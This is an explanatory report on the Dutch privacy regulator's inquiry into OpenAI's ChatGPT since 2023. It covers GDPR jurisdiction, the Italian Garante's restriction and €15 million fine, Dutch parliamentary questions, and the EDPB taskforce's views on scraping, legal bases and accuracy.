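# The Dutch data protection authority's inquiry into OpenAI and ChatGPT since 2023

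## Why could the Dutch regulator question OpenAI in 2023?

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) is the independent authority that enforces data protection law in the Netherlands. On 7 June 2023 it announced that it had written to OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, to ask how the service uses personal data. That August, the Dutch government welcomed the letter in its written answers to parliament, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het aan banden leggen van ChatGPT vanwege privacyzorgen* (Rijksoverheid, 2023).

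OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran the service from California and had no European headquarters, so the AP could approach the company without going through a regulator in another country. The Italian authority had already done so by then, with much greater effect.

### The AP and the law it enforces

The relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, or AVG in Dutch), which has applied throughout the European Union since 25 May 2018. The Dutch act implementing it, the UAVG, sets up the AP and regulates its independence, tasks and powers, according to *Bescherming gegeven?*, an evaluation of the act.

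Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes a name in an old forum post as well as a customer file, even if the information was already public. Language models learn from very large amounts of text. According to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025), OpenAI told the Italian authority that 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The training data may therefore include information about people who have never used ChatGPT.

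OpenAI is the controller for ChatGPT, meaning that it decides why and how to process personal data and is legally responsible for the processing. The processing is lawful only if it has one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows processing without consent if the processing is necessary for an interest that the person's rights do not outweigh.

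People also have the right to ask the controller which data it holds about them and receive a copy (access), to have errors corrected (rectification), and in certain cases to have data deleted (erasure). They can object to processing based on legitimate interest. That right does not apply in the same way to processing based on a contract, so a company's choice of legal basis affects what people can demand of it.

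Articles 55 to 58 of the GDPR (*Section 2 Competence, tasks and powers*) set out what each national authority may do on its own territory. It can investigate without a complaint, order a controller to provide any information it needs, carry out audits, and obtain access to data and premises. If it finds an infringement, it can reprimand the company, order it to change its processing within a set period, order the erasure of data, or impose a fine. It can also temporarily or permanently limit or ban processing. A letter with questions is mild compared with most of these measures. In its annual report for 2022, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) lists fines, reprimands and orders under penalty (where a company pays if it fails to comply) alongside guidance to organisations.

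### One lead authority or thirty

The GDPR can apply to a Californian company like OpenAI because it covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. Which authority may enforce it is a separate question. OpenAI later told the Italian authority that it had not targeted Italy at the launch, when ChatGPT was available only in English. The authority still considered itself competent, citing the GDPR's rules on territorial scope and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, according to Chiara.

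As for who enforces, the GDPR has a rule known as the one-stop-shop, which spares a company with European offices from dealing with every national regulator separately. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which those regulators cooperate, explains the procedure in the EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023). It runs as follows:

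1. Establish whether there is "cross-border processing". The term has a technical meaning. Either the company processes data in the context of establishments in several member states, or it has a single establishment in the Union and the processing substantially affects, or is likely to affect, people in more than one member state.
2. Find the company's main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If another European establishment takes the decisions on why and how to process the data, and has the power to have them carried out, that one counts instead.
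3. The authority of that country becomes the lead authority. It coordinates the investigation and is the company's sole point of contact for the processing. Authorities elsewhere keep a say if the processing substantially affects their residents or if they have received a complaint.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a food retailer has its headquarters in Rotterdam and makes all decisions there about using customer data for marketing. The AP is then the lead authority for that processing, including for customers in other countries. The lead authority can also differ by activity. If a bank runs its banking from Frankfurt but its Vienna office decides on insurance data, a German authority leads on banking and an Austrian one on insurance.

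A company cannot declare a convenient country to be its base. The EDPB rules out such "forum shopping" and requires the company to be able to prove where it makes the relevant decisions.

OpenAI did not get past step 1, because both forms of cross-border processing require an establishment in the Union. ChatGPT therefore did not legally count as cross-border processing, however many Europeans used it. Under the guidelines, a company without any establishment in the EEA must deal with the local authority in every member state where it is active, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them. The Dutch minister for legal protection, Weerwind, applied this rule to OpenAI in a written exchange with the member of parliament Van Raan (Van Raan and Weerwind, 2023, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). The minister wrote that OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU and that all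 European privacy authorities were therefore equally competent. This remained the position until 15 February 2024, when the one-stop-shop began to apply because of OpenAI's Irish establishment.

Because the authorities had equal competence, each could act immediately, but only for its own territory. The drawback was that OpenAI could face about thirty parallel inquiries, each with a different outcome.

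### The Italian restriction of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, acted first. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other users' conversations and exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses, billing details and partial card data. Press reports of the leak prompted the Garante to open an investigation on its own initiative, and on 30 March its president issued an urgent order temporarily limiting OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy.

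The order covered much more than the leak. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings: OpenAI did not properly inform people about the processing, it had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its algorithms, ChatGPT's output about people did not always match the facts, and the service had no age checks. The last finding had some importance because OpenAI's own terms set a minimum age of 13. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restates these concerns and describes the risk that children would receive answers unsuited to their development.

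The Garante restricted the processing of data, and OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, though news reports generally spoke of a ban. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. It offered a meeting on 3 April, its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and in letters of 6 and 7 April it asked the authority to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then offered to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met a set of conditions, most of which correspond to one of the original concerns.

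| Concern | What the Garante required |
|---|---|
| Information | A notice for users and non-users on how OpenAI processes data for training and on their rights; new users must be able to read it before registering |
| Legal basis for training | For users' data, consent or legitimate interest instead of contract; tools for objecting, for non-users and, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest, for users too |
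| Accuracy | A tool for correcting false data about a person or, where correction is technically impossible, erasing the data |
| Age | An immediate age gate relying on the age a user enters; a plan by 31 May for actual age verification, starting by 30 September at the latest |

OpenAI had until 30 April to introduce the notices, the tools and the age gate, and to change the legal basis. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance with the Garante.

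The Garante's condition on accuracy was unusual because it accepted in advance that OpenAI might be unable to correct what its model produced about someone, and allowed deletion instead. The Garante ruled out contract as a legal basis for training and let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest, but in its press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT*, it kept the power to examine that choice later. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition on legal basis without the Garante having found the training lawful.

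ChatGPT was available again in Italy on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy and linked to it from the sign-up page. It had also created an online form for opting out of processing and a procedure for erasing information that people considered inaccurate, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The form for keeping chats out of the training data was open to all European users, and the Garante's statement, quoted in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), refers to additional information for European users and non-users. The Italian order therefore gave people in the Netherlands some protection, although it had no legal force there.

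The investigation continued, with age verification and the media campaign still outstanding. Chiara recounts that the campaign soon caused a separate dispute because OpenAI ran it without first getting the Garante's agreement.

Meanwhile, the EDPB (2023) announced on 13 April that its members had discussed the Italian action and decided to launch a taskforce on ChatGPT, to cooperate and exchange information on possible enforcement. The minutes, the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), give consistency as the reason. They list the Dutch authority as attending and leave participation in the taskforce to authorities "interested in joining".

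### Questions in the Dutch parliament

On 1 May 2023, three days after ChatGPT returned to Italy, Van Raan, a member of the Dutch lower house for the Party for the Animals (PvdD), put eighteen written questions to the government (Van Raan, 2023, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Van Raan asked whether the Netherlands should treat ChatGPT as Italy had, and whether the government would ask the Dutch data protection authority (AP) for urgent advice on blocking it.

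Weerwind answered on 30 May and declined to ask for the advice. He wrote that the AP was represented in the European taskforce and so was already helping to assess the matter. He also trusted that the AP would speak publicly about ChatGPT when there was reason to, and it did so eight days later.

In the rest of his answers, Weerwind said he did not know which personal data ChatGPT processed in the Netherlands and could only repeat the legal bases that OpenAI named on its website: contract, legitimate interest and consent. It was up to the regulator to judge whether ChatGPT met the requirements and to decide whether to restrict it, because the GDPR assigns enforcement to the national authorities, which set their own priorities.

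Weerwind, the minister, saw no difference in advance between the rules that applied to ChatGPT in Italy and in the Netherlands, because all the Italian authority's questions about ChatGPT derived directly from the GDPR. Dutch law therefore did not prevent the AP from issuing an order like the Italian one. The AP had the same power and grounds, and it was for the AP to decide whether to use them.

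Van Raan also asked about the March data leak. The AP had told the minister that it had received no notification of a leak of Dutch users' data. Van Raan and Weerwind also state that, because OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU, it had to notify the AP only if the leak involved Dutch residents. Together, these statements might suggest that the leak involved no Dutch residents.

The lack of a notification to the Dutch authority is weak evidence that the leak did not affect Dutch users, and the minister's answer left that question open. OpenAI had notified only the Irish authority, assuming it would inform the others. Italy's Garante received no notification either, although OpenAI emailed 440 affected users in Italy. Chiara reports that the Garante rejected the company's explanation. It held that the one-stop-shop did not apply at the time, so OpenAI should have notified every authority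 whose residents the leak affected. According to the law firm Wiggin, the EDPB's updated guidelines on data breaches set out the same duty for companies without an EU establishment.

The final questions concerned future AI systems and whether the AP had the knowledge and staff to supervise them. Weerwind, the minister, considered its expertise sufficient and pointed to extra funding, rising to €8 million a year from 2025. He also mentioned the directorate for the coordination of algorithms (DCA), which the AP had created in early 2023. The DCA gathers and shares knowledge about the risks of algorithms across sectors and promotes joint guidance among regulators, while existing supervisors remain responsible for enforcement. The AP questioned OpenAI about personal data as part of its ordinary privacy supervision.

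## What did the AP ask OpenAI, and what did it suspect?

The AP described its letter to OpenAI in a short announcement on 7 June 2023, which the trade magazine Security Management reprinted. The AP was concerned about how organisations that use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) handle personal data, and it planned several actions, starting with OpenAI. It noted that 1.5 million people in the Netherlands had used ChatGPT in its first four months.

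### The announcement, point by point

The AP wanted to know whether and how OpenAI trains its model on prompts, the text people type into ChatGPT. People ask the chatbot about marital disputes and medical problems, so prompts can contain very personal information. Article 5 of the GDPR allows a company to collect personal data only for specified purposes and forbids later use that is incompatible with them. A person who describes a medical problem wants an answer, and training the next model is a different purpose. OpenAI needs a legal basis for that purpose too, and Article 13 requires it to tell users the purpose and the legal basis when it collects the data. Article 9 also prohibits processing health data unless one of its exceptions applies.

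The AP also had questions about how OpenAI collects personal data from the internet and uses it. The central rule here is Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires a legal basis for processing personal data. A company that scrapes web pages, copying them automatically, has no contract with most of the people who appear on them and can hardly ask them all for consent, so in practice the only basis left is legitimate interest. Article 14 requires the company to inform people whose data it obtained elsewhere, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

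The remaining points concerned what ChatGPT produces about people. The AP warned that the content may be "inaccurate, outdated, inappropriate or offensive", as quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog asks ChatGPT for “clarification” on data* (2023). Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The GDPR does not prohibit offensive text as such, but a false and offensive claim about an identifiable person is inaccurate personal data. The AP added that it was unclear whether and how OpenAI could correct or delete such data, which people have rights to request under Articles 16 and 17.

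The AP said it had asked OpenAI about prompts and scraping. Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Watchdog Wants to Know How ChatGPT Handles Personal Data* (2023) reports the same two questions, based on a statement the AP emailed that day. The AP presented inaccurate output and its correction only as concerns, so it is unclear whether it asked OpenAI about them.

Neither the letter nor any reply from OpenAI appears to be public. The letter's contents are known only from the AP's summary, in which the AP wrote that it wanted to know these things "among other things", so there were probably more questions. The AP said only that it had asked for clarification, so it is unclear whether the letter was a formal order to provide information. The AP later called its work on OpenAI an *onderzoek*, a Dutch word that can mean a formal investigation or just an inquiry.

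### Tax returns in a training dataset

On the day of the announcement, the weekly magazine De Groene Amsterdammer published an investigation into the Dutch text used to train chatbots. Joris Veerbeek of Utrecht University's Data School and Eva Hofman of the magazine carried out the investigation, according to the university's *Article by Data School and De Groene on the sources of ChatGPT* (2023).

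They analysed mC4, a multilingual dataset that Google compiled from 71 monthly scrapes in the Common Crawl archive and used for its mT5 model. The largest source in the Dutch part was docplayer.nl, with 3.6%, according to Techzine's *‘ChatGPT based on illegal sites, private data and piracy’*. Tripadvisor.nl followed with 1.9% and the website of Dutch court judgments with 1.2%. Docplayer.nl constantly copies documents from elsewhere online, including complete CVs, tax returns and files from data leaks. The dataset also contains private phone numbers from classified advertisements.

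OpenAI is not known to have used mC4. De Groene concluded that it very probably had because, according to Techzine's account, multilingual datasets are hard to compile and therefore few. OpenAI's statement to the Italian authority that it used public sources such as Common Crawl, from which Google made mC4, gives this some support. But developers can select and filter Common Crawl differently, so the percentages for mC4 may not hold for ChatGPT. The investigators also criticised OpenAI's quality filter as poor for Dutch text, which again assumes that ChatGPT's training data resembled mC4. They did establish that a dataset made for training language models drew heavily on a site full of private documents. De Groene Amsterdammer's *Heeaal leuk mensen Haha* (2025) later summarised the finding more broadly, as one about the Dutch sources on which developers train chatbots.

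Van Raan, the member of parliament who had questioned the government about ChatGPT in May, submitted new questions the next day. He asked whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on millions of unlawfully obtained docplayer.nl documents, and whether these were full of tax returns and citizen service numbers (BSNs, which identify people to the Dutch government).

In the answers that Rijksoverheid published on 21 August, Weerwind, the minister for legal protection, confirmed none of this. He had no information about how ChatGPT processes data and could not verify journalism about a private company's conduct. He also knew too little about docplayer.nl to take a position, and left that to the regulator or, if a crime was suspected, to the public prosecutor. According to Techzine, the AP and the National Cyber Security Centre had already found the site illegal, yet it was still online. Van Raan also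 wanted the minister to urge the AP to rule quickly, with blocking ChatGPT as an option. Weerwind replied that the AP had already taken a step by writing to OpenAI.

### What the AP told the government in October 2023

The AP set out its suspicions more fully four months after the announcement. The Ministry of the Interior had asked it to comment on a draft position on the use of online generative AI by central government. The reply, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Concept-standpunt gebruik online generatieve AI Rijksoverheid* (2023), is a letter of 11 October to Van Huffelen, the state secretary for digital affairs. In it the AP listed four risks:

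- Developers may have obtained their training data unlawfully. Much of it comes from scraping, and where it includes personal data, a legal basis is "unlikely".
- Developers do not check whether the text they collect is correct, so they may be processing false information about people.
- Correction and deletion are difficult or impossible. A model has no explicit link between a person and a piece of data, which makes it unclear whether a developer can find and change what the model has learned about someone.
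- Users can enter other people's personal data in a prompt, or ask for them, and there is little oversight of the processing that follows.

The AP added that some models are freely available to copy. If such a model processes personal data unlawfully, it will do so in many places, and a corrected version may not reach everyone who uses it.

The AP's suspicions concerned generative AI in general, and it gave ChatGPT, Google Bard and the image generator Midjourney as examples. The AP did not explain why it thought a legal basis unlikely, and it made no finding against OpenAI. It wrote that its inquiry into the company was ongoing and that the European taskforce was coordinating the authorities' actions.

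The AP's advice on government use was nevertheless strict. The draft position discouraged online generative AI for the time being, unless providers met the legal requirements. The AP thought that "discourage" gave departments room to ignore the position. It pointed out that the ministry had the power to issue a binding rule, and advised it to use that rule to prohibit such use. The only possible exception would be if everyone involved properly met the GDPR's accountability requirement, under which an organisation must comply with the data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. A department that wanted to use ChatGPT would need evidence of compliance beforehand, including from the provider.

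The AP also wanted the position to cover pilots and experiments. It asked why the draft applied only to central government when the same concerns existed elsewhere, such as at local authorities. Models that an organisation runs on its own computers, such as Llama 2, have to meet the same legal requirements, including those on training.

### The State Advocate's more favourable view

The government published the AP's letter alongside a legal opinion that was more favourable to developers on scraping. The State Advocate (*landsadvocaat*), the law firm that acts for the Dutch state, wrote the opinion, which is dated 10 October 2023, one day before the AP's letter. Landsadvocaat's *Gebruik generatieve AI-tools* (2023) concludes that a developer can, under certain conditions, rely on legitimate interest to process personal data in training data.

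The State Advocate based this mainly on decisions by two foreign regulators. After the Italian order, OpenAI had changed its legal basis for collecting training data from contract to legitimate interest, and the Italian authority had accepted this for the time being. The French authority, the CNIL, had addressed scraping in its case against Clearview AI, a company that collected photographs of faces from the web. The CNIL held that public data remain personal data and that nobody has general permission to reuse them. It also wrote that a company's economic interest must be weighed against people's rights and reasonable expectations. The State Advocate inferred that an economic interest can in principle be sufficient.

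Both decisions are compatible with the view that scraping for AI training can be lawful, but neither strongly supports it, because no regulator had examined and approved such training in either case. The Italian authority had expressly kept the power to examine OpenAI's choice later, and the CNIL had fined Clearview AI €20 million.

The State Advocate was also much less optimistic about the GDPR's other requirements. Scraped data very probably include special categories of data, such as health or sexual orientation, and a legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing these. Scrapers would find it practically impossible to obtain explicit consent, and the exception for scientific research or statistics would help only in specific cases. The opinion describes the duty to inform people as a significant obstacle and the contents of ChatGPT's training data as notoriously obscure. Collecting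 text in bulk is also difficult to reconcile with data minimisation, the principle that limits processing to what is necessary, although the State Advocate thought a proportionality test could ease the conflict.

The two sets of advice were close in practice and differed mainly on whether developers could lawfully have trained their models on scraped personal data at all. The State Advocate first recommended that civil servants not use online generative AI until regulators such as the AP and the EDPB had given further guidance. Failing that, it recommended that the government allow such use only under strict conditions, with technical and organisational measures to keep personal and confidential data out of prompts. It found that in most cases civil servants would have no legal basis for entering personal data.

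### The tennis association ruling

The State Advocate wrote that a purely economic interest was "of course" no obstacle to relying on legitimate interest, and noted in a footnote that the AP disagreed. The EU's Court of Justice was already considering that question in a case about the Dutch tennis association, the KNLTB.

In 2018 the KNLTB provided its members' personal data to two sponsors for payment. A sports shop received names and addresses for a leaflet, and a gambling company also received dates of birth, phone numbers and email addresses for a telephone campaign. The AP fined the association €525,000 in December 2019, and the association went to court. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2024), the AP argued that an interest is legitimate only if it is enshrined in law, while the KNLTB argued that any interest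 is legitimate unless it is contrary to the law.

On 4 October 2024 the Court rejected the AP's interpretation. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ rules on commercial interests as legitimate interest* (2024), an interest does not have to be laid down in law to be legitimate. Hogan Lovells' *CJEU clears the air* adds that purely commercial interests may not be categorically excluded. The AP accepted the correction in its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), writing that it had thought a commercial interest could not be a legitimate interest on its own, but the Court had held that it could.

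After the ruling, the AP can no longer reject OpenAI's legal basis for scraping merely because OpenAI trains its models for profit. The ruling does not settle whether OpenAI needs to scrape so much personal data, or whether its interest outweighs the rights of the people whose data it scrapes. The European taskforce had discussed the same test in a report in May 2024, before the ruling.

Several points in the judgment also favour a strict approach. The CJEU repeated that the grounds for processing data without consent must be interpreted narrowly, and that the company must prove its processing is lawful. It also cited the GDPR's recital on reasonable expectations, which gives weight to the relationship between the person and the company. The tennis players had at least joined the association, whereas someone whose name is in an old forum post usually has no relationship with OpenAI and could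 hardly have expected the post to be used to train a chatbot.

It is unclear how much the ruling weakens the AP's October 2023 statement that scraping was unlikely to have a legal basis. The AP may have relied on the interpretation that the Court later rejected, but it could have reached the same conclusion on the grounds of necessity or the balance of interests.

### A chatbot in a children's app

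The AP did not mention children in its published summary of the letter to OpenAI, although the lack of age checks was one of the Italian authority's concerns. The AP raised the subject in September 2023 with a different company, whose chatbot was part of an app popular with children.

The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported that the AP had asked the company how transparent the app was about its use of data and whether the company had properly considered how long to keep the data. The AP believed that minors were not aware enough of the risks of chatbots. It said they should know what happens to their messages and whether they are talking to a machine or a person. The AP would decide on further steps after receiving the answers.

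For legal reasons, the AP declined to name the company during the inquiry, but said it would name it if it found abuses. It had named OpenAI because the Italian restriction had already made OpenAI's name public.

Two members of parliament had raised similar concerns that spring about My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat that resembles ChatGPT and initially presented itself as a real person. The state secretary replied that Snapchat's owner had since changed this (Stoffer, Drost and Van Huffelen, 2023, *Vragen van de leden Stoffer (SGP) en Drost (ChristenUnie)*). The similarity does not establish that Snapchat was the app in question. The AP does not appear to have published any outcome of its inquiry. Since it had promised to name the company only if it found abuses, it may have found none or never finished the inquiry.

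### What happens to prompts now

Sources other than the AP have since publicly answered its question whether OpenAI trains on prompts. DutchNews.nl reported that by June 2023 OpenAI was already telling users they could turn off their chat history to control which conversations it could use for training, so it could use the others. The Dutch foundation Privacy First also writes that personal data from ChatGPT are used to develop AI models further, and sees an indirect commercial purpose in this because better models make the product more valuable.

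This kind of setting protects the person who types the prompt, but the prompt may contain information about other people. In August 2024 the AP warned companies about chatbots after several leaks of private information. In one case it described, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024), a family doctor's assistant had entered patients' data into a program based on ChatGPT. The technology company stored the data on its servers and could use them for training. The patients had no say in the assistant's settings and may not have known that the company had their data.

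In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies, in a project known internally as Project Lily. Constantin (2026) writes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that usernames are hidden, but a summary of the chatbot's "memories" of the user may appear above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live.

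OpenAI says that a separate model, Privacy Filter, removes personal information first. It also says the filter can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. In the AP's example of someone asking about a marital dispute, the details of the story may identify the person even without a name.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication and afterwards referred to a help page. Constantin argues that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations, whether or not a contractor could identify the users. Constantin bases this on a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a case about the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks.

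## What did the European taskforce do, and what did it lead to?

The EDPB created the ChatGPT taskforce on 13 April 2023. National authorities used it to exchange information about OpenAI and to try to agree on how the GDPR applies to ChatGPT. The taskforce could not rule that OpenAI had broken the law, order it to change anything or fine it, because those powers stayed with the national authorities.

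Several national data protection authorities were already looking at ChatGPT. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists inquiries in Spain, France, Poland and several German states, as well as the Italian one. The French authority had received at least five complaints. The Polish case began when the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about biographical details that ChatGPT had made up.

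### The mandate and the questionnaire

The EDPB specified the taskforce's mandate on 16 January 2024, nine months after creating the taskforce, and decided at the same meeting to publish interim results. The *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (EDPB, 2024) lists three tasks for the members: to exchange information on their dealings with OpenAI and on enforcement, to coordinate what they told the public about enforcement, and to quickly identify the issues on which they needed a common approach.

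The taskforce also drew up a common questionnaire, which several authorities sent to OpenAI. The questions covered the legal basis for processing, what OpenAI tells people, data security, how long it keeps data, and how people can exercise their rights, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. The law firm Philip Lee says the questionnaire was five pages long. Using the same questions let the authorities compare OpenAI's answers and gave the company less opportunity to tell regulators different things.

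Little is known about the AP's role in the taskforce beyond its membership. It is unclear whether the AP sent OpenAI the questionnaire. The questionnaire overlaps with the AP's letter of June 2023, but it also covers security and retention periods, which are not in the AP's public summary of that letter. The EDPB wrote that "several" authorities had opened investigations using their powers to order information and carry out audits. It did not name them in its introduction, so the AP may or may not be among them.

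Coordination may also have slowed the national cases. Various authorities were reportedly waiting for the taskforce to finish before making any decisions, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

### OpenAI's Irish company takes over

OpenAI incorporated a subsidiary in Dublin, OpenAI Ireland Limited, on 24 March 2023, four days after the ChatGPT data leak and six days before the Italian order. This had no immediate effect on the regulators' powers, because an establishment under the GDPR requires real activity through stable arrangements, and incorporation alone does not meet that test.

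On 15 February 2024, OpenAI Ireland became responsible for the data of users in the European Economic Area, and the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised it as OpenAI's establishment in the EU. From then on, the one-stop-shop applied and the DPC was the lead authority for OpenAI's cross-border processing.

From then on, an authority such as the AP could no longer take an ordinary final decision of its own about how ChatGPT processes data across Europe. As a "concerned" authority, it could still object to the lead authority's draft decision, but only once there was a draft. In the DPC's case against WhatsApp, the Dutch authority was among those that objected to the Irish draft, and the EDPB then issued a binding decision that forced the DPC to raise the fine to €225 million (PPC Land, 2026).

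It was less clear which authority should handle what OpenAI had done before 15 February 2024. The taskforce wrote in a footnote to its report that authorities should transfer pending proceedings to the lead authority if the infringements were of a "continuing or continuous nature". This allowed the argument that national authorities could keep cases about infringements that were already over by that date, such as a failure to report a leak in March 2023. The Italian authority relied on that argument and later lost its case because of it.

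### The report of May 2024

The taskforce's report is dated 23 May 2024. It contains preliminary views and does not prejudge what each authority will conclude in its own investigation, according to the announcement reprinted in PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). Some coverage did not distinguish these preliminary views from final conclusions. The taskforce made no finding that OpenAI had infringed the GDPR, and had no power to make one.

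Its most useful step was to split ChatGPT's processing into stages, because each may need its own legal justification:

1. collecting training data, by scraping or by reusing existing datasets;
2. pre-processing the data, which includes filtering;
3. training the model;
4. handling prompts and producing output;
5. training the model further on prompts.

The first three stages mostly affect people who have no dealings with OpenAI. The last two start with a user's prompt, which may be about someone else.

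OpenAI relied on legitimate interest for scraping and for training on users' prompts and uploaded files, according to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*. The taskforce did not reject this, and wrote that safeguards can tip the balance between the company's interest and people's rights in the company's favour. Its examples were precise collection criteria, leaving out certain kinds of data or certain sources, such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training.

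These suggestions are demanding for a developer because the personal data are scattered through ordinary sentences on billions of web pages, and a model needs some of the data to answer questions about public figures. The taskforce did not set a standard for how much filtering is enough, but it put the burden of proof on OpenAI to show that its measures work.

**Sensitive data.** One exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, such as health data, covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The taskforce held that being on a publicly accessible page is not enough, because the person must have intended to make the information public. It accepted that nobody can check this for every item in a huge scrape, and wanted OpenAI to filter out sensitive data both when choosing what to collect and immediately after collecting it.

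**Fairness.** A company may not shift its own legal risks onto its users, so OpenAI cannot avoid responsibility with a clause in its terms that makes users answerable for the personal data they type in. The taskforce reasoned that because ChatGPT is open to the public, OpenAI must expect people to enter personal data and must handle it lawfully.

**Transparency.** The taskforce thought OpenAI might be exempt from individually informing people whose data it had scraped. The exemption does not cover data that OpenAI collects directly from users. OpenAI must tell them clearly that it may train on what they type, which was also one of the AP's concerns in June 2023.

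**Accuracy.** The taskforce noted that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to produce text that is not necessarily factually correct, but that users are likely to believe what it says about people. It said OpenAI should therefore tell users that the output "may be biased or made up", as quoted by Global Relay. Such measures help users avoid misreading the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

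This is probably the report's sharpest statement about OpenAI, but the taskforce did not say what would be sufficient. A model that generates likely sequences of words will sometimes produce false statements about real people. It is hard to see how any chatbot could comply fully with the accuracy principle if it applies to every such statement. Regulators need to explain any limits to the principle.

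When OpenAI could not correct data about people for technical reasons, it suggested that they ask for erasure instead. The taskforce noted this and called on OpenAI to keep improving the ways people can exercise their rights. Erasure is a poor substitute for correction if someone wants ChatGPT to give their right date of birth, because OpenAI can then at most stop it from giving any date.

### The legal basis stays open

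The report disappointed people who wanted to know whether training on scraped data was lawful. The privacy writer Luiza Jarovsky called that question the elephant in the room. *EU ChatGPT Taskforce* quotes her argument that the EDPB should either explain why legitimate interest works differently for companies that scrape, or require them to follow the normal rules.

Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, of the law firm Morrison Foerster, objected that the report was too strict. They read it as barring developers from training on sensitive data scraped from public websites. The firm's *Using special categories of data* (2024) summarises their view that this would make functional language models impossible and conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The taskforce's wording was somewhat softer, since it said that filtering could help a developer meet the requirements. But filters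 miss some sensitive data, and the taskforce did not explain what legal basis covers the data that remain.

Part of the answer came from a dispute about Meta. In June 2024 the DPC persuaded the company to pause its plan to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, then asked the EDPB for an opinion. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024. Unlike the taskforce's report, it is a formal opinion of the whole Board, adopted under the GDPR's procedure for keeping national authorities consistent. It deals with three matters.

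The EDPB confirmed that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and using AI models. The developer has to state a lawful, specific and real interest, such as building a conversational assistant, and show that it could not achieve this with less personal data. Whether people's rights override that interest depends partly on what they could reasonably expect, including whether they knew their data were online, where the developer got the data and whether they have any relationship with the developer. The EDPB listed measures that can help the developer meet this test, such as respecting websites' instructions against scraping, keeping opt-out lists and leaving time between collection and training so that people can object.

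The EDPB also considered whether a trained model still contains personal data. It held that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or of obtaining them through prompts, is insignificant. Authorities must assess this case by case, and the developer must document it. Some developers argue instead that a model is anonymous because it holds only numbers.

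If a company trained its model unlawfully, authorities may impose corrective measures, including erasing the dataset or the model itself. Another company should appropriately check how the developer made the model before deploying it. If the model is anonymous, however, the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful under the GDPR.

The State Advocate had reached much the same conclusion on legitimate interest for the Dutch government 14 months earlier, based on weaker legal authority. After the Opinion, the AP's statement that a legal basis for scraping was "unlikely" is harder to maintain as a general rule, although a regulator could still reach that conclusion for a particular model. The EDPB did not assess ChatGPT and expressly left sensitive data outside the Opinion, so it did not answer Moerel and Storm's objection.

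### The only fine

Three days after the EDPB adopted the Opinion, on 20 December 2024, the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. The decision itself was dated 2 November. The Garante held OpenAI responsible for five infringements:

- It had not notified the Garante of the data leak of 20 March 2023.
- It had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began processing the data.
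- Its privacy policy did not inform people properly.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

The Garante faulted OpenAI only for failing to show that it had settled on a legal basis in time. It did not rule that legitimate interest can never cover scraping. The list of charges does not include accuracy, one of the Garante's main concerns in 2023.

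The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the campaign order. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

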